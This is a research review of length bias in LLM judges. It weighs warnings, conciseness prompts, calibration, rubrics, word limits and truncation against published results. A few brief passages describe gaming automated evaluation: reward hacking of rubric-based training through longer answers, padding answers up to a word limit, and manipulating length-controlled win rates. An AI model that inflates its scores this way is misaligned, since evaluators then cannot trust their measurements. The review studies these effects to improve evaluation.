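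Another possible explanation is that warnings work better on factual questions than on maths problems. A judge that knows the relevant fact may only have to stop giving weight to a citation or a confident tone. In a maths problem it has to work out the number, and a warning about length does not help with that. Yin and colleagues' results on two further biases fit this explanation. They tested a bias toward polished formatting, again with maths problems, and the warning slightly lowered the accuracy of all three judges. They tested a bias toward confident wording with questions about misconceptions, and the warning raised the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b and Gemma by 3.6 points each (Claude was already at 99.0%). Overall, the warnings failed on both sets of maths problems and mostly worked on both sets of factual questions.

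The prompts make this more plausible. Both the standard prompt and the warning forbid the judge to explain its choice, while the review prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning. Some of the benefit of self-review may therefore come from working through the problem. The judges kept their default reasoning settings, so some may have reasoned through the problem before answering even under the standard prompt.

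An older result supports the same conclusion. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten maths questions, each judged in both orders, and found that it accepted a wrong answer 14 times out of 20 with the default prompt. It accepted a wrong answer six times when told to solve the problem first, and three times when given a correct solution to refer to. The default and solve-first prompts contained the same sentence about length, so that sentence cannot account for the difference between their results.

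More reasoning does not explain the whole gain, though. In tests by Yin and colleagues, Claude scored 94.0% on the length pairs with no review, 94.8% with a generic review in which it considered whether "any systematic bias" had affected its verdict, and 98.6% with a review that named verbosity bias. The generic review thus produced less than a fifth of the specific review's gain. A review that described all seven biases in the study, without saying which one applied, reached 97.8%. Yin and colleagues call general self-critique nearly as effective as the specific kind, which is fair for several of the other biases but not for length.

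Naming the bias therefore seems to matter when the judge reviews a verdict, even though naming it in advance did almost nothing. A judge looking for an unnamed bias may never check the arithmetic. Having the judge solve each problem before choosing, with no mention of bias, would be a useful control, but Yin and colleagues do not report one.

### Length or missing working?

The answers in the maths pairs differ in more than length, because one is a bare number and the other shows steps the judge can check. A judge could follow the instruction to ignore length and still choose the longer answer because it shows its reasoning. This weakens Yang and colleagues' result as a test of the instruction, since their instruction mentioned only length. It matters less for the newer study, where the warning explicitly covered shown work and still failed.

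The right answer in these pairs is also always the shorter one, so overcorrection would look like success. This is a particular concern for a review that names verbosity bias, because the reviewer could object to every verdict for the longer answer and be right each time.

Yang and colleagues trained one version of their critic only to label verdicts as biased or unbiased, without written reasoning, and it learned to treat the shorter answer as the right one. On a new set of problems where the longer answer was always right, its accuracy fell to zero. The version trained on written reasoning still worked. However, that test measured how well the critic detects bias, not whether a judge that uses its feedback makes good decisions when the longer answer is better. Yin and colleagues do not report such a test for self-review.

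The critic also seems to do more than remove length bias. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller judge, chose the right answer in only 47.4% of pairs when both answers showed their working, which is no better than guessing. With the critic's help, it was right in 92.0% of the pairs with bare numbers. Removing a preference for length should not make a judge so much better than it was when the lengths were similar, so the critic must have supplied something else. This may have been the solution itself, which the critic works out in at least some of its written analyses. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures fit a simple removal of bias, with 93.0% when both answers showed their working and 94.0% with the critic.

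### Answers to open-ended questions

Most of what chatbots write is not maths, and Yang and colleagues also tested a set of short factual questions. One asks what a bridge is mainly for. The right answer is to cross an open space or gap, and the wrong answer is that it generates electricity, followed by several sentences about pressure sensors and batteries. Both answers are in plain language, and only the wrong one is lengthened. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose correctly 71.2% of the time, and critics with 8 and 14 billion parameters raised this to 79.6% and 88.2%. This experiment tested only the critics, not the instruction to ignore length. Both research groups leave open-ended answers to future work.

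If warnings work better where the judge already knows the relevant facts, the maths results may underestimate how well an ignore-length instruction works elsewhere. But a warning about invented citations gives the judge something specific to discount. Length may be harder to ignore in an open-ended answer, because it is mixed up with detail that the judge is supposed to reward, as in the MT-Bench prompt.

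Soumik's study, which compares answers with expanded versions of themselves, comes closer to ordinary use. It tests nine ways of running a judge, such as swapping the order of the answers, taking a majority vote over several calls, and requiring step-by-step analysis before the verdict. Soumik does not describe any of them as an instruction to ignore length. None of the nine consistently reduced the preference for longer answers across all five judges. Step-by-step analysis did raise Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on LLMBar from 74.0% to 87.0%, so reasoning can also help a judge find the better answer outside maths.

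How much an instruction can help also depends on how much bias there is to remove. Norman and colleagues found almost none on MT-Bench, where the most biased judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored only 0.010 on their measure. On the maths pairs, the same model's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 52.8% when the working was removed from the correct answer. The sizes of the two results can't be compared, but a judge with almost no length bias on one set of answers can evidently have a serious weakness on another.

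An evaluator can check the instruction by running the same judge on the same pairs with and without it. The pairs should include some where the longer answer is better, to reveal overcorrection. Detecting a small effect takes a fairly large sample. If a judge picks the longer answer about 60% of the time, the formula above gives a margin of five points with roughly 740 pairs. Fewer may be enough because both runs use the same pairs.

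## Does it help to ask the judge for conciseness, or for scores on set criteria?

Asking the judge for conciseness changes its standards, whereas telling it to ignore length only rules out one influence on its verdict. Given the short and padded answers to the question about boiling an egg, a judge that ignored length perfectly would call them equal, while a judge that valued conciseness would prefer the short one. With the informative answer, the judge that valued conciseness must also decide whether the reader wanted the extra advice.

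Another way to change the judge's standards is to give it a rubric, a list of criteria to score one by one. Brevity may or may not be one of the criteria.

In one task, summarising forum posts, asking a judge for conciseness brought its win rates closer to human ones. The evidence for rubrics is weaker. In the most detailed test, the more elaborate prompts mostly increased the preference for longer answers.

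### A request for concise summaries

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, trained models to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit and used GPT-4 to judge the results. Their simple prompt asked which of two summaries better covered the most important points of the post. With this prompt, GPT-4 preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. They therefore wrote a second prompt, which also said the summary should leave out unimportant or irrelevant details and added: "A good summary is both precise and concise."

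To choose between the prompts, the researchers collected verdicts from volunteers, who saw only the simple question. The volunteers compared three models with the same baseline, a model trained with a reinforcement learning method called PPO. The first was trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), the paper's new method, which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The second was trained only to imitate human-written summaries. The third was the PPO model itself, set to choose words much more randomly.

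All figures in the table are percentages.

| | DPO | Imitation only | Randomised PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, people | 58 | 43 | 17 |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with simple prompt | 47 | 27 | 13 |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with concise prompt | 54 | 32 | 12 |
| Agreement with people, simple prompt | 70 | 77 | 86 |
| Agreement with people, concise prompt | 67 | 79 | 85 |
| Agreement between two people | 65 | – | 87 |

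Compared with the simple prompt, the concise prompt moved the win rates GPT-4 assigned closer to the human ones by seven points for DPO and five for the imitation model, but one point further away for the randomised model. GPT-4 slightly preferred the PPO summaries to the DPO summaries with the simple prompt, but preferred DPO with the concise prompt, as people did. Rafailov and colleagues used the concise prompt for their main results on summaries.

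The samples are small. The DPO column uses 150 pairs of summaries, so a gain of seven points is about ten verdicts, and a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of eight points. The win rates are also reported without the summaries' lengths, so it is unclear whether GPT-4's preference for length weakened or it responded to the request to leave out irrelevant details.

### Why the averages improved and the single verdicts did not

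Agreement on individual verdicts hardly changed, and for DPO it fell from 70% to 67%. This is possible because errors in opposite directions cancel out in a win rate but not in an agreement rate.

Let *u* be the share of verdicts where GPT-4 chose the tested summary and the person chose the opponent's, and let *v* be the share where they chose the other way round. Then

agreement = 1 − (u + v),

GPT-4's win rate − human win rate = u − v.

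For DPO with the simple prompt, u + v is 30 points and u − v is −11, so u is 9.5 and v is 20.5. With the concise prompt, u + v is 33 and u − v is −4, so u is 14.5 and v is 18.5. The concise prompt therefore led GPT-4 to deny DPO a deserved win two points less often, but to give it an undeserved win five points more often. Most of the improvement in the win rate came from new errors that offset the old ones.

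The imitation model fared better. Its missed wins fell from 19.5 to 16 points, while its undeserved wins rose only from 3.5 to 5. (These shares assume that all the figures come from the same verdicts, and rounding could shift each by most of a point.)

Errors that cancel out may be acceptable on a leaderboard but not in training. This experiment gives little evidence that asking for conciseness corrects individual verdicts. People disagreed with each other on 35% of the DPO verdicts, so the agreement rate had little room to rise.

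### Subtracting superficial appeal

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Bias of Large Language Model Evaluation*, use an extra prompt to estimate the bias and then subtract it. Their prompt-level calibration has four steps:

1. The judge scores each answer as usual.
2. A second prompt asks the same judge about the answer's superficial quality, which covers features such as wordiness, fluency and an engaging tone.
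3. The evaluator rescales both sets of scores to run from 0 to 1.
4. The evaluator subtracts the superficial score, multiplied by a weight α, from the ordinary score. The answer with more left over wins.

Suppose a plain answer that follows the instruction scores 0.6 overall and 0.3 for superficial quality, and a polished answer that misses the point scores 0.7 and 0.8. With α at 0.5, the plain answer keeps 0.45 and the polished one 0.30, so the verdict changes. (The paper prints the rescaling upside down, so that the lower result would win, but this does not affect which answer the method chooses.)

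Like regression adjustment, this method subtracts an estimated bias, but it bases the estimate on the judge's opinion of each answer rather than on word counts, so it can correct individual verdicts. It also removes some of the credit for fluency and tone, and the results do not show how much of its effect comes from correcting length bias.

Zhou and colleagues tested three versions of the second prompt with GPT-4 on LLMBar. Of LLMBar's five sets, Natural contains ordinary pairs and the other four are adversarial. The table shows accuracy in percent.

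| Set | No calibration | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 88.0 | 83.5 | 83.0 | 82.0 |
| Neighbor | 37.3 | 45.5 | 45.5 | 44.4 |
| Manual | 56.5 | 65.2 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| GPTOut | 79.8 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 86.2 |
| GPTInst | 64.1 | 70.7 | 69.0 | 73.9 |

Every version improved results on all four adversarial sets and worsened them on the ordinary pairs. The average over the five sets rose from 65.2% to between 69.1% and 69.8%, but the adversarial sets make up four fifths of that average. Version 1 gained a mean of 6.9 points on the adversarial sets and lost 4.5 on the ordinary pairs, so the calibration improves results overall only if at least 39% of an evaluator's pairs resemble the adversarial ones. For the other two versions, the threshold is about 45%. Few ordinary benchmarks are likely to contain that many misleading pairs.

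Even after the gain on Neighbor, GPT-4 did worse there than random guessing, and far worse than a judge that always picks the shorter answer.

A larger α subtracts more of the superficial quality from the score. Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy on the adversarial sets rose with α at first, while accuracy on the ordinary pairs stayed roughly level. Accuracy fell on both when α went above 0.8. They conclude that an evaluator should not remove superficial quality completely, because people value detail and fluency too.

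A related method in the same paper worked better, but it requires more than a prompt. It compares the probabilities a model assigns to an answer before and after being trained to follow instructions. With text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, it raised accuracy from 43.3% to 72.8% on Neighbor and from 70.0% to 71.5% on the ordinary pairs. Users of most commercial judges can't access those probabilities or the earlier version of the model.

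### Scores on set criteria

A rubric might reduce length bias by focusing the judge on specific qualities, but it might also increase the bias because some of those qualities take more words to achieve.

Soumik tested a rubric with five criteria: accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. The judge scores each from 1 to 5 and then gives a separate verdict, which need not follow the scores. Completeness and depth are easier to show in a longer answer, and no criterion covers brevity.

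This rubric had little effect on accuracy. On 400 human-labelled comparisons from MT-Bench, changes in agreement ranged from a 1.0-point loss for GPT-4o to a 2.2-point gain for Llama 3.3, and none was statistically significant. On LLMBar, accuracy changed by two points or less for four of the five judges, but fell from 66.5% to 58.5% for Llama 3.3. Soumik does not report the rubric's effect on the preference for longer answers separately.

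Newer judges still give longer answers higher scores when they use a rubric. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, scored medical answers for accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. An answer twice as long scored 0.59 points higher on average, after controlling for the question, the judge, the model that wrote the answer and its place in the list. In simulated consultations, doubling the length was associated with ranking 1.7 to 3.0 places higher out of eight. The longer answers may simply have been better, and the study has no completed review by physicians to settle this.

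The judges also ranked the answers to 100 of the questions without any criteria. These rankings agreed with the rubric-based ones on which answer was better in 91.5% of pairs. A rubric that removed a strong preference for length would probably have changed the order more.

The type of criteria may matter more than whether the judge uses a rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that longer answers met more of the criteria that require something to be present, but that length had essentially no link to meeting criteria that require something to be absent. A rubric made mostly of things to include therefore gives longer answers an advantage, even if each item is reasonable.

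### Padded and shortened answers

Soumik used controlled pairs of answers to show how prompts change a judge's preference for length itself. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 50 questions on mathematics, coding, creative writing, facts and following instructions, then wrote a longer version of each answer that was supposed to elaborate without adding new facts. The shorter answers averaged 64 words and the longer ones 178.

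In 16 of the 50 pairs, the rewrite that was meant to expand the original came out shorter. Soumik kept these pairs and scored every verdict by which answer was actually longer. These 16 pairs are not a clean test of padding, because the longer answer is the original and the shorter rewrite may have lost some content.

Each of the 25 pairs with a cut-off answer consists of a thorough answer of about 485 words and the same answer cut to about 182 words, ending on a complete sentence.

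Two of the strategies have published results for length. One requires step-by-step analysis before the verdict. The other, the combined strategy, adds the five-part rubric to that analysis, asks the judge twice with the order of the answers swapped, and declares a tie if the two verdicts differ. The table gives the preference scores on the 50 pairs. A score is positive when the judge preferred the longer answer.

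| Judge | Plain prompt | Step by step | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

(One summary passage in the paper still attributes a preference for shorter answers to all five judges. It contradicts these figures and probably dates from an earlier analysis that confused an answer's length with its position.)

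Compared with the plain prompt, eight of the ten scores moved toward longer answers, one did not change, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro with the combined strategy moved toward shorter answers. The average score rises from +0.18 to +0.30 with step-by-step analysis and to +0.33 with the combined strategy. The rise with the combined strategy is a little surprising, because declaring a tie whenever the verdicts differ should pull the scores toward zero.

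Soumik suggests that the elaborate prompts may make the longer answer seem more thorough. The rubric's requirement for completeness and depth would fit this explanation, but most of the increase in length bias appeared with step-by-step analysis alone. That analysis did reduce another bias, Claude's preference for formatted text, from 0.68 to 0.49. On its own, swapping the order of the answers changed the length scores by at most 0.16.

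With 50 pairs, the margin of error on a score can reach about 0.28. Claude's −0.12 means it chose the shorter answer six more times than the longer one, and GPT-4o's −0.04 means a difference of two, so neither judge clearly differs from neutral. Most of the individual changes are also within the noise. Their common direction is more convincing, but the strategies share the same pairs and much of the same prompt, so the eight increases are not independent evidence. Soumik ran the tests between April and June 2025, and newer judges may respond differently.

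The judges did well when the longer answer was more complete. They chose it in 88% to 100% of the 25 pairs with the plain prompt, and the range was the same with the other two strategies. One pair equals four percentage points, so these differences mean little.

The combined strategy raised agreement with people on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude, from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 65.0% to 69.5% for Llama, but it also shifted all three judges toward longer answers in the controlled pairs. An evaluator who looked only at agreement would adopt the strategy without noticing that shift. Claude's agreement may have risen partly because it declared fewer ties; its share of ties on MT-Bench fell from 24% to 12%.

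### When a request for brevity goes too far

A fixed request for brevity pushes every judge toward shorter answers, whatever its initial bias. If the request lowers the log-odds of choosing the longer of two equally good answers by 0.6, a judge that starts at +0.8 goes from choosing the longer answer 69% of the time to 55%, which is closer to the unbiased 50%. But a neutral judge goes from 50% to 35%, and a judge that starts at −0.3 goes from 43% to 29%, so both become more biased toward shorter answers. Regression adjustment avoids this error because it estimates the direction of the bias.

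The example is invented, and the experiments do not test it directly. Rafailov and colleagues asked for conciseness from only one judge, which favored longer summaries than people did. Soumik measured judges whose length biases differed to begin with, but did not ask them for conciseness. Even so, the same wording is unlikely to suit both Llama 3.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.

*Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) tests how a conciseness criterion affects the scores that judges give a system for answering questions in various languages from English documents. The judges give a correct and well-supported answer 1.0 if it is concise and 0.8 if it is slightly wordy. When the researchers deleted the conciseness criterion, the average score, out of 100, rose from 71.50 to 73.35 with a Qwen judge and from 70.45 to 71.80 with a Llama judge. They conclude that the criterion had penalised more complete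 answers.

This is weak evidence of overcorrection. Deleting a criterion that can only lower scores would raise them whether or not the answers deserved the penalty, and the comparison includes no human ratings to check whether they did. The change is also small. If every affected answer moved from 0.8 to 1.0, about 9% of answers changed with the Qwen judge and 7% with the Llama judge.

A judge can favour a short answer too much even when the prompt doesn't ask for conciseness. For ordinary chat questions, Rafailov and colleagues asked GPT-4 only which response was more helpful. In one example, the question was what 7 plus 2 makes. The trained model answered nine and then rambled about an invented method for memorising numbers, while the competing answer was just "11". GPT-4 chose the wrong answer, "11", and called it direct and accurate, an error that a request for conciseness would hardly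 have prevented.

Some evaluators word the criterion to penalize answers that are too short as well as those that are too long. In *GOPO* (2026), the judge picks a winner on each of five criteria and the majority decides. One criterion is whether an answer is too brief, too verbose or just right for the question. Under the scoring guide in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025), the judge should treat an answer that is too brief to be helpful as incomplete, not concise.

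Such wording avoids biasing the judge in one direction, but the judge still has to recognise the right length. *ConCISE* (2025) found that general-purpose judge prompts had limited success in matching human ratings of conciseness, whereas its own purpose-built measure picked the same answer as people in 94% of pairs. It also notes that what counts as concise depends on the context.

The safest way to use a conciseness prompt is to check it against human verdicts for the same judge and the same kind of task. Rafailov and colleagues did this with about 600 verdicts on Reddit summaries. They then used the prompt on news articles, which their human study did not cover, and changed only the words "forum post".

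## What happens when the answering models are told to be brief?

Unlike a change to the judge's prompt, a brevity constraint reduces the number of long answers that reach the judge. It can be a soft request, such as "be concise", or a word limit, such as "use 150 words or less".

When a prompt asks for brevity without setting a word limit, like the concise prompt in the gameability tests, models may shorten their answers by different amounts. A word limit sets the same maximum for every model, and an evaluator can check it by counting words, but it does not make the answers equally long because a model can stop well short of the limit.

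### How AlpacaEval-LI works

Yuan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* that for many questions, no answer length is right until someone states one. Their example is a request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff, which a few sentences, a few paragraphs or a long document could all satisfy. In real use, the context often shows what length is wanted, since a spoken reply usually has to be shorter than one on a laptop screen. Benchmark questions lack that context, so the judge has to guess what length the reader wanted. They conclude that the question itself should state the length, and that correcting the scores afterwards does not remove the ambiguity.

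Their benchmark, AlpacaEval-LI ("length-instructed"), uses 802 of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions. The other three already specified a length. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large answer each instruction in the ordinary way.
2. The shortest of the three answers becomes the baseline answer, and its word count becomes the limit.
3. The tested model receives the instruction with a sentence in front asking for an answer of at most that many words.
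4. An answer over the limit loses automatically, however good it is.
5. GPT-4 compares every other answer with the baseline answer. It sees the original instruction but not the limit.

The baseline answer therefore always complies, and no model had to shorten it to fit. GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers exceeded the limit on 91.1% of questions, Claude 3 Opus's on 57.8% and Mistral Large's on 49.7%, so Mistral Large must have supplied about half of the baseline answers and GPT-4 Turbo fewer than a tenth.

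The limits brought answer lengths closer together. On the standard questions, the average answer was 219 words for Claude 3 Opus, 282 for GPT-4o, 302 for Llama 3 70B and 324 for GPT-4 Turbo. With limits, all four averages were between 154 and 183 words. But each limit was based on the lengths of three models' answers rather than on what a reader needed, so it removes the ambiguity about length but isn't evidence that anyone wanted an answer of that length.

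### Separating compliance from quality

In 2024, several leading models broke the limits on more than a third of the questions. The table shows the results in percent.

| Model | Answers over the limit | Win rate | Win rate within the limit | Length-controlled win rate, standard AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 10.2 | 38.5 | 42.9 | 34.4 |
| GPT-4o | 39.0 | 35.7 | 58.5 | 57.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 37.0 | 32.9 | 52.2 | 40.5 |
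| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 46.1 | 29.9 | 55.5 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 49.3 | 29.2 | 57.6 | 55.0 |
| Mistral Large | 17.6 | 28.8 | 35.0 | 32.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.0 | 22.5 | 24.2 | 22.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 28.2 | 11.3 | 15.7 | 13.9 |

An answer over the limit adds nothing to the win rate, so

win rate = (share of answers within the limit) × (win rate among those answers).

Yuan and colleagues do not report the second factor, but we can calculate it from the two figures they do report. GPT-4o kept within the limit 61.0% of the time, so its second factor is 35.7 / 0.610, or 58.5%. The fourth column shows the same calculation for every model.

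Llama 3 70B leads the benchmark because it complies with the length limits more often. Among answers within the limit, it won only about 43% of comparisons, against 52% for Claude 3 Opus, 55% for the November version of GPT-4 Turbo and 59% for GPT-4o. The same calculation on MT-Bench-LI, a smaller set of 240 questions with length limits, gives 36% for Llama 3 70B and between 50% and 53% for the other three.

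The win rate within the limit also puts all eight models in the same order as regression adjustment does on the standard benchmark. AlpacaEval-LI's own win rate has a rank correlation of 0.67 with the length-controlled win rate, compared with 0.93 for the plain win rate. Eight models are a small sample, and some of them are far apart in quality. Still, the results suggest that the limit and the regression rank quality similarly, and that AlpacaEval-LI's own win rate obscures this because it also reflects whether models obey the limit.

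Each model's answers within the limit come from a different set of questions, which could in principle reverse the models' ranking. The April version of GPT-4 Turbo broke limits above 200 words especially often, so its remaining answers come disproportionately from questions with shorter limits, while Llama's come from nearly all the questions. If all of Llama's wins fell on the 61% of questions where GPT-4o complied, Llama would have won 63% of them, more than GPT-4o did. That is unlikely, but ruling it out would require comparing the models on the questions where both complied.

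Whether to score quality separately from compliance with the length limit depends on the purpose. If a form accepts only 150 words, even an excellent answer of 160 words is useless, so the combined win rate is the relevant one. An evaluator who only wants to remove length bias has little reason to treat ten extra words as worse than a factual error.

### Differences in length below the limit

The baseline answer sets the word limit, so an answer that complies is never longer than the baseline. A judge that favours length therefore cannot reward the tested model for extra words, but it can still mark the model down for writing fewer. In one example from the paper, a model given limits of 20, 40 and 80 words wrote 12, 31 and 70 words.

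This may have hurt Llama 3 70B, whose answers averaged 154 words, compared with 180 for GPT-4o. Length bias could explain part of Llama's lower win rate within the limit. But the averages include answers over the limit, which raise GPT-4o's average more than Llama's, so the length gap between their answers within the limit is probably smaller.

Yuan and colleagues present length limits as a way to stop models gaining from longer answers. A limit does stop a model gaining from padding beyond it, but the model can still gain by padding its answer up to the limit. A developer could also have a program count the words and ask for a new answer whenever one is too long.

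They also show that length instructions can change the score even after regression adjustment. They took a version of Llama 3 8B trained to obey length limits, varied the limits, and obtained length-controlled win rates from 23% to 29%. They treat this as evidence that the regression can still be manipulated. But as with the concise prompts, some of the difference may reflect real differences in answer quality.

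### Do newer models keep to word limits?

Compliance with length limits still varies widely in 2026. In *MA-Bench*, Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) had 20 models write military planning briefs from long packets of documents. They set a limit of 3,000 words in the prompt and told the models that any text beyond it would not count, but 289 of the 660 briefs were still too long.

Seven models, including GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5, never exceeded the limit. Claude Opus 5 exceeded it in 27 of 30 briefs and Claude Fable 5.1 in 39 of 50. Gemini 3.8 Flash exceeded it in all 30, averaging 5,239 words. Models from the same developer can therefore differ widely in how often they keep to the limit, and more capable models don't necessarily do so more often.

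If MA-Bench had counted every overlong brief as a loss, its best model, Muse Spark 1.3, would have lost the 23 of its 30 briefs that exceeded the limit. The benchmark instead grades the first 3,000 words of an overlong brief and discards the rest.

The limit seems to act partly as a target. With it, GPT-6 Astra's average fell from 7,084 words to 2,333, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from fewer than 1,800 to 2,090. A maximum can thus narrow differences in length by making short answers longer as well as long answers shorter, even though it sets only an upper bound.

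Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also measured how closely the models' scores followed the length of their briefs. Their judge checks each brief against a list of expert requirements rather than comparing it with another answer. The rank correlation between a model's average length and its score was 0.70 without a limit and 0.26 with the limit. Some of this drop is automatic, because length is measured before the briefs are cut, and words removed by the cut cannot raise the score. The models' ranking changed little, with a correlation of 0.95 between the two versions, though Claude Opus 5 rose from third place to first when the limit was removed.

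An evaluator who wants answers of equal length could ask for an exact number of words, but models are much worse at hitting an exact length than at staying under a maximum. In *LIFEBench* (2025), a benchmark of length instructions, 23 of 26 models scored below 60 out of 100 when the prompt asked for an exact length. The best, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 75.4. For targets of 4,096 words or more, no model consistently scored above 40.

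However, answers may not need to hit a target length exactly for a comparison to be fair. Xie and Lee (2025), in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, asked 11 models to answer MT-Bench questions at exact lengths. OpenAI's o4-mini hit the target 46.9% of the time, and every other model less than 10%. But the average miss was only 1.7% of the target for o4-mini and 6.3% for GPT-4.1, rising to 23.3% for DeepSeek-R1. A 6% gap in length probably wouldn't sway a judge much, even though many such misses would count as losses under a strict word limit.

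Models miss the requested length because they have no built-in counter for the words they have written. When Xie and Lee asked models to count the words in a sentence, average accuracy was at least 95% for one or two words and below 20% for ten. Their remedy is to have the model write a number before each word, counting down to zero. The evaluator then deletes the numbers.

With GPT-4.1, the countdown raised the share of answers that hit the target length exactly from 9.7% to 74.9%, but the average quality score from an o4-mini judge fell from 4.84 to 4.06 out of ten. When the model wrote a free draft and then revised it with the countdown, it hit the target exactly 66.9% of the time and scored 5.33. Composing and counting at the same time seems to have caused much of the loss in quality. GPT-4o's score barely changed with the countdown, and the scores of three small Qwen models rose.

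### Does brevity make answers less accurate?

A length limit can remove content that the reader needs. On MA-Bench, where a perfect brief scores 1, models scored 0.098 higher on average without the limit, and 18 of the 20 improved. GPT-6 Astra gained 0.078 by writing three times as much. With the limit, the benchmark therefore also tests whether a model puts the most important points first.

A shorter answer may also leave no room to correct a false assumption in the question. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), a safety benchmark from the company Giskard, tested this with questions based on satirical articles. One asks which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if a certain party wins an election. In the example of a bad answer, the model names Italy and describes a secret agreement between the Italian and French leaders.

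Each of 17 models answered about 430 such prompts with neutral instructions and about 446 with instructions to be brief, for example to answer "in a few words". Asking for brevity significantly lowered 11 models' resistance to misinformation, by up to 20%. The 11 included GPT-4o, Mistral Large and three Claude models. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B showed no significant change. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that brevity keeps a model from giving the explanation needed to reject a false claim.

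Language models judged these answers too, so a preference for length might have contributed to the result. That preference is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the judges only had to decide whether an answer presented the satirical claim as true. The greater problem is that the result may not extend far to ordinary benchmarks. Few AlpacaEval instructions contain a false claim like this, and a limit of 150 words leaves far more room for a correction than "a few words" does.

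The original study also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer and might notice a false premise even when the answer has to be short. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) included such models and found that they resisted leading questions with false premises no better than other models did. It does not report a new comparison of brief and neutral instructions, so it remains unclear how much a request for brevity harms current models.

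Brevity can also improve accuracy. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested 31 models on 1,485 problems and picked out the 115 on which small models did better than large ones. Hakim then asked four larger and three smaller models to answer these problems in under 50 words for maths and under 10 for reading comprehension. The larger models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the smaller models' fell by 3.1 points. Hakim argues that large models introduce errors by elaborating too much.

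This gain looks larger than it would be elsewhere because Hakim chose problems on which the large models had done badly. Almost any change of prompt therefore had more room to raise their accuracy than to lower it. A reworded prompt that did not mention brevity would have been a useful control. The 115 problems are also only 7.7% of the full set. If brevity had no effect on the other problems, a gain of 26.3 points on these would raise overall accuracy by about two points.

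The benefit also depended on the task and on how much of the answer the instruction cut. On reading comprehension, asking for brevity did not narrow the gap between large and small models. Hakim attributes this to the need to connect information from several sentences. When Hakim asked for only the final answer, accuracy fell for both large and small models.

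## Can answers be cut or rewritten to equal length?

The tested model may not follow a brevity constraint. An evaluator can instead change the length of the finished answers before they go to the judge, by cutting off the end or having a language model rewrite them.

### Cutting off the end

The evaluator can truncate both answers at a fixed number of tokens, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* still recommended in 2026, or truncate the longer answer to the length of the shorter one. Only the second method guarantees equal lengths, because a fixed limit leaves answers already below it unchanged.

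Suppose someone asks whether it is safe to eat cooked rice left out overnight. One answer has 20 words: "No. Rice can carry spores that survive cooking, and reheating may not destroy the toxin they produce. Throw it away."

The other answer has 36 words: "Cooked rice looks harmless, and many people reheat it the next day. If it went straight into the fridge, that is usually fine. Left out overnight, though, it can make you ill, so throw it away."

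The second answer, when cut to 20 words, ends at "If it went straight into the fridge, that". Both answers originally gave the same advice, but now only the first gives any, and the second seems to suggest that the rice is safe. Cutting for length has therefore made the second answer worse. Truncation also favours answers that open with their conclusion over those that end with it, as worked maths solutions usually do.

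tianpan.co's *Your LLM Judge Has a Length Bias, a Position Bias* (2026), a blog post for practitioners, proposes truncation as a check on the judge. The evaluator cuts the longer answer to match the shorter one, or pads the shorter one with neutral filler, and runs the judge again. If more than 10% of the verdicts change, length is distorting the scores. But a judge that preferred the longer rice answer and switched after the cut would count as biased, even though it may have been right both times. Filler has a similar problem, since some judges mark down obvious padding.

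Judges usually notice missing text, as Soumik's cut-off answers and the truncation attack on AlpacaEval showed, but they differ in how heavily they penalise it. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) compares five judges' scores for 35 truncated answers from an AI dental hygiene coach with their scores for 365 complete ones. All five judges gave the truncated answers lower marks for following instructions, but the drop was four times as large for Claude Sonnet 5.5 as for Granite-4.2-30B. Claude also found hallucinations (invented facts) more often in the truncated answers, by 33 percentage points, while for Granite the difference was about one point. GPT-6.1 Sol rated the truncated answers as slightly more complete. The truncated answers were not shortened versions of the complete ones, so some of the differences in scores may have other causes.

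*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) uses truncation more cautiously. Language models argue for rival answers, and a judge decides between them. To counter the judge's verbosity bias, the researchers set a word limit, generated several versions of each argument and kept those within the limit. They cut an argument only when too few versions complied, and then added a note that the text had been truncated, so the judge at least knew why the argument stopped.

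The beginning of an answer seems to carry much of the information about which answer is better. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, keeping only the first part of each answer. With one dataset, accuracy on a standard test was 75.9% after training on full answers, 75.9% with the first half of each answer, 76.4% with the first 40% and 70.0% with the first third. A direct test of truncation would instead compare a judge's verdicts on answers cut to equal length with people's verdicts on the full answers.

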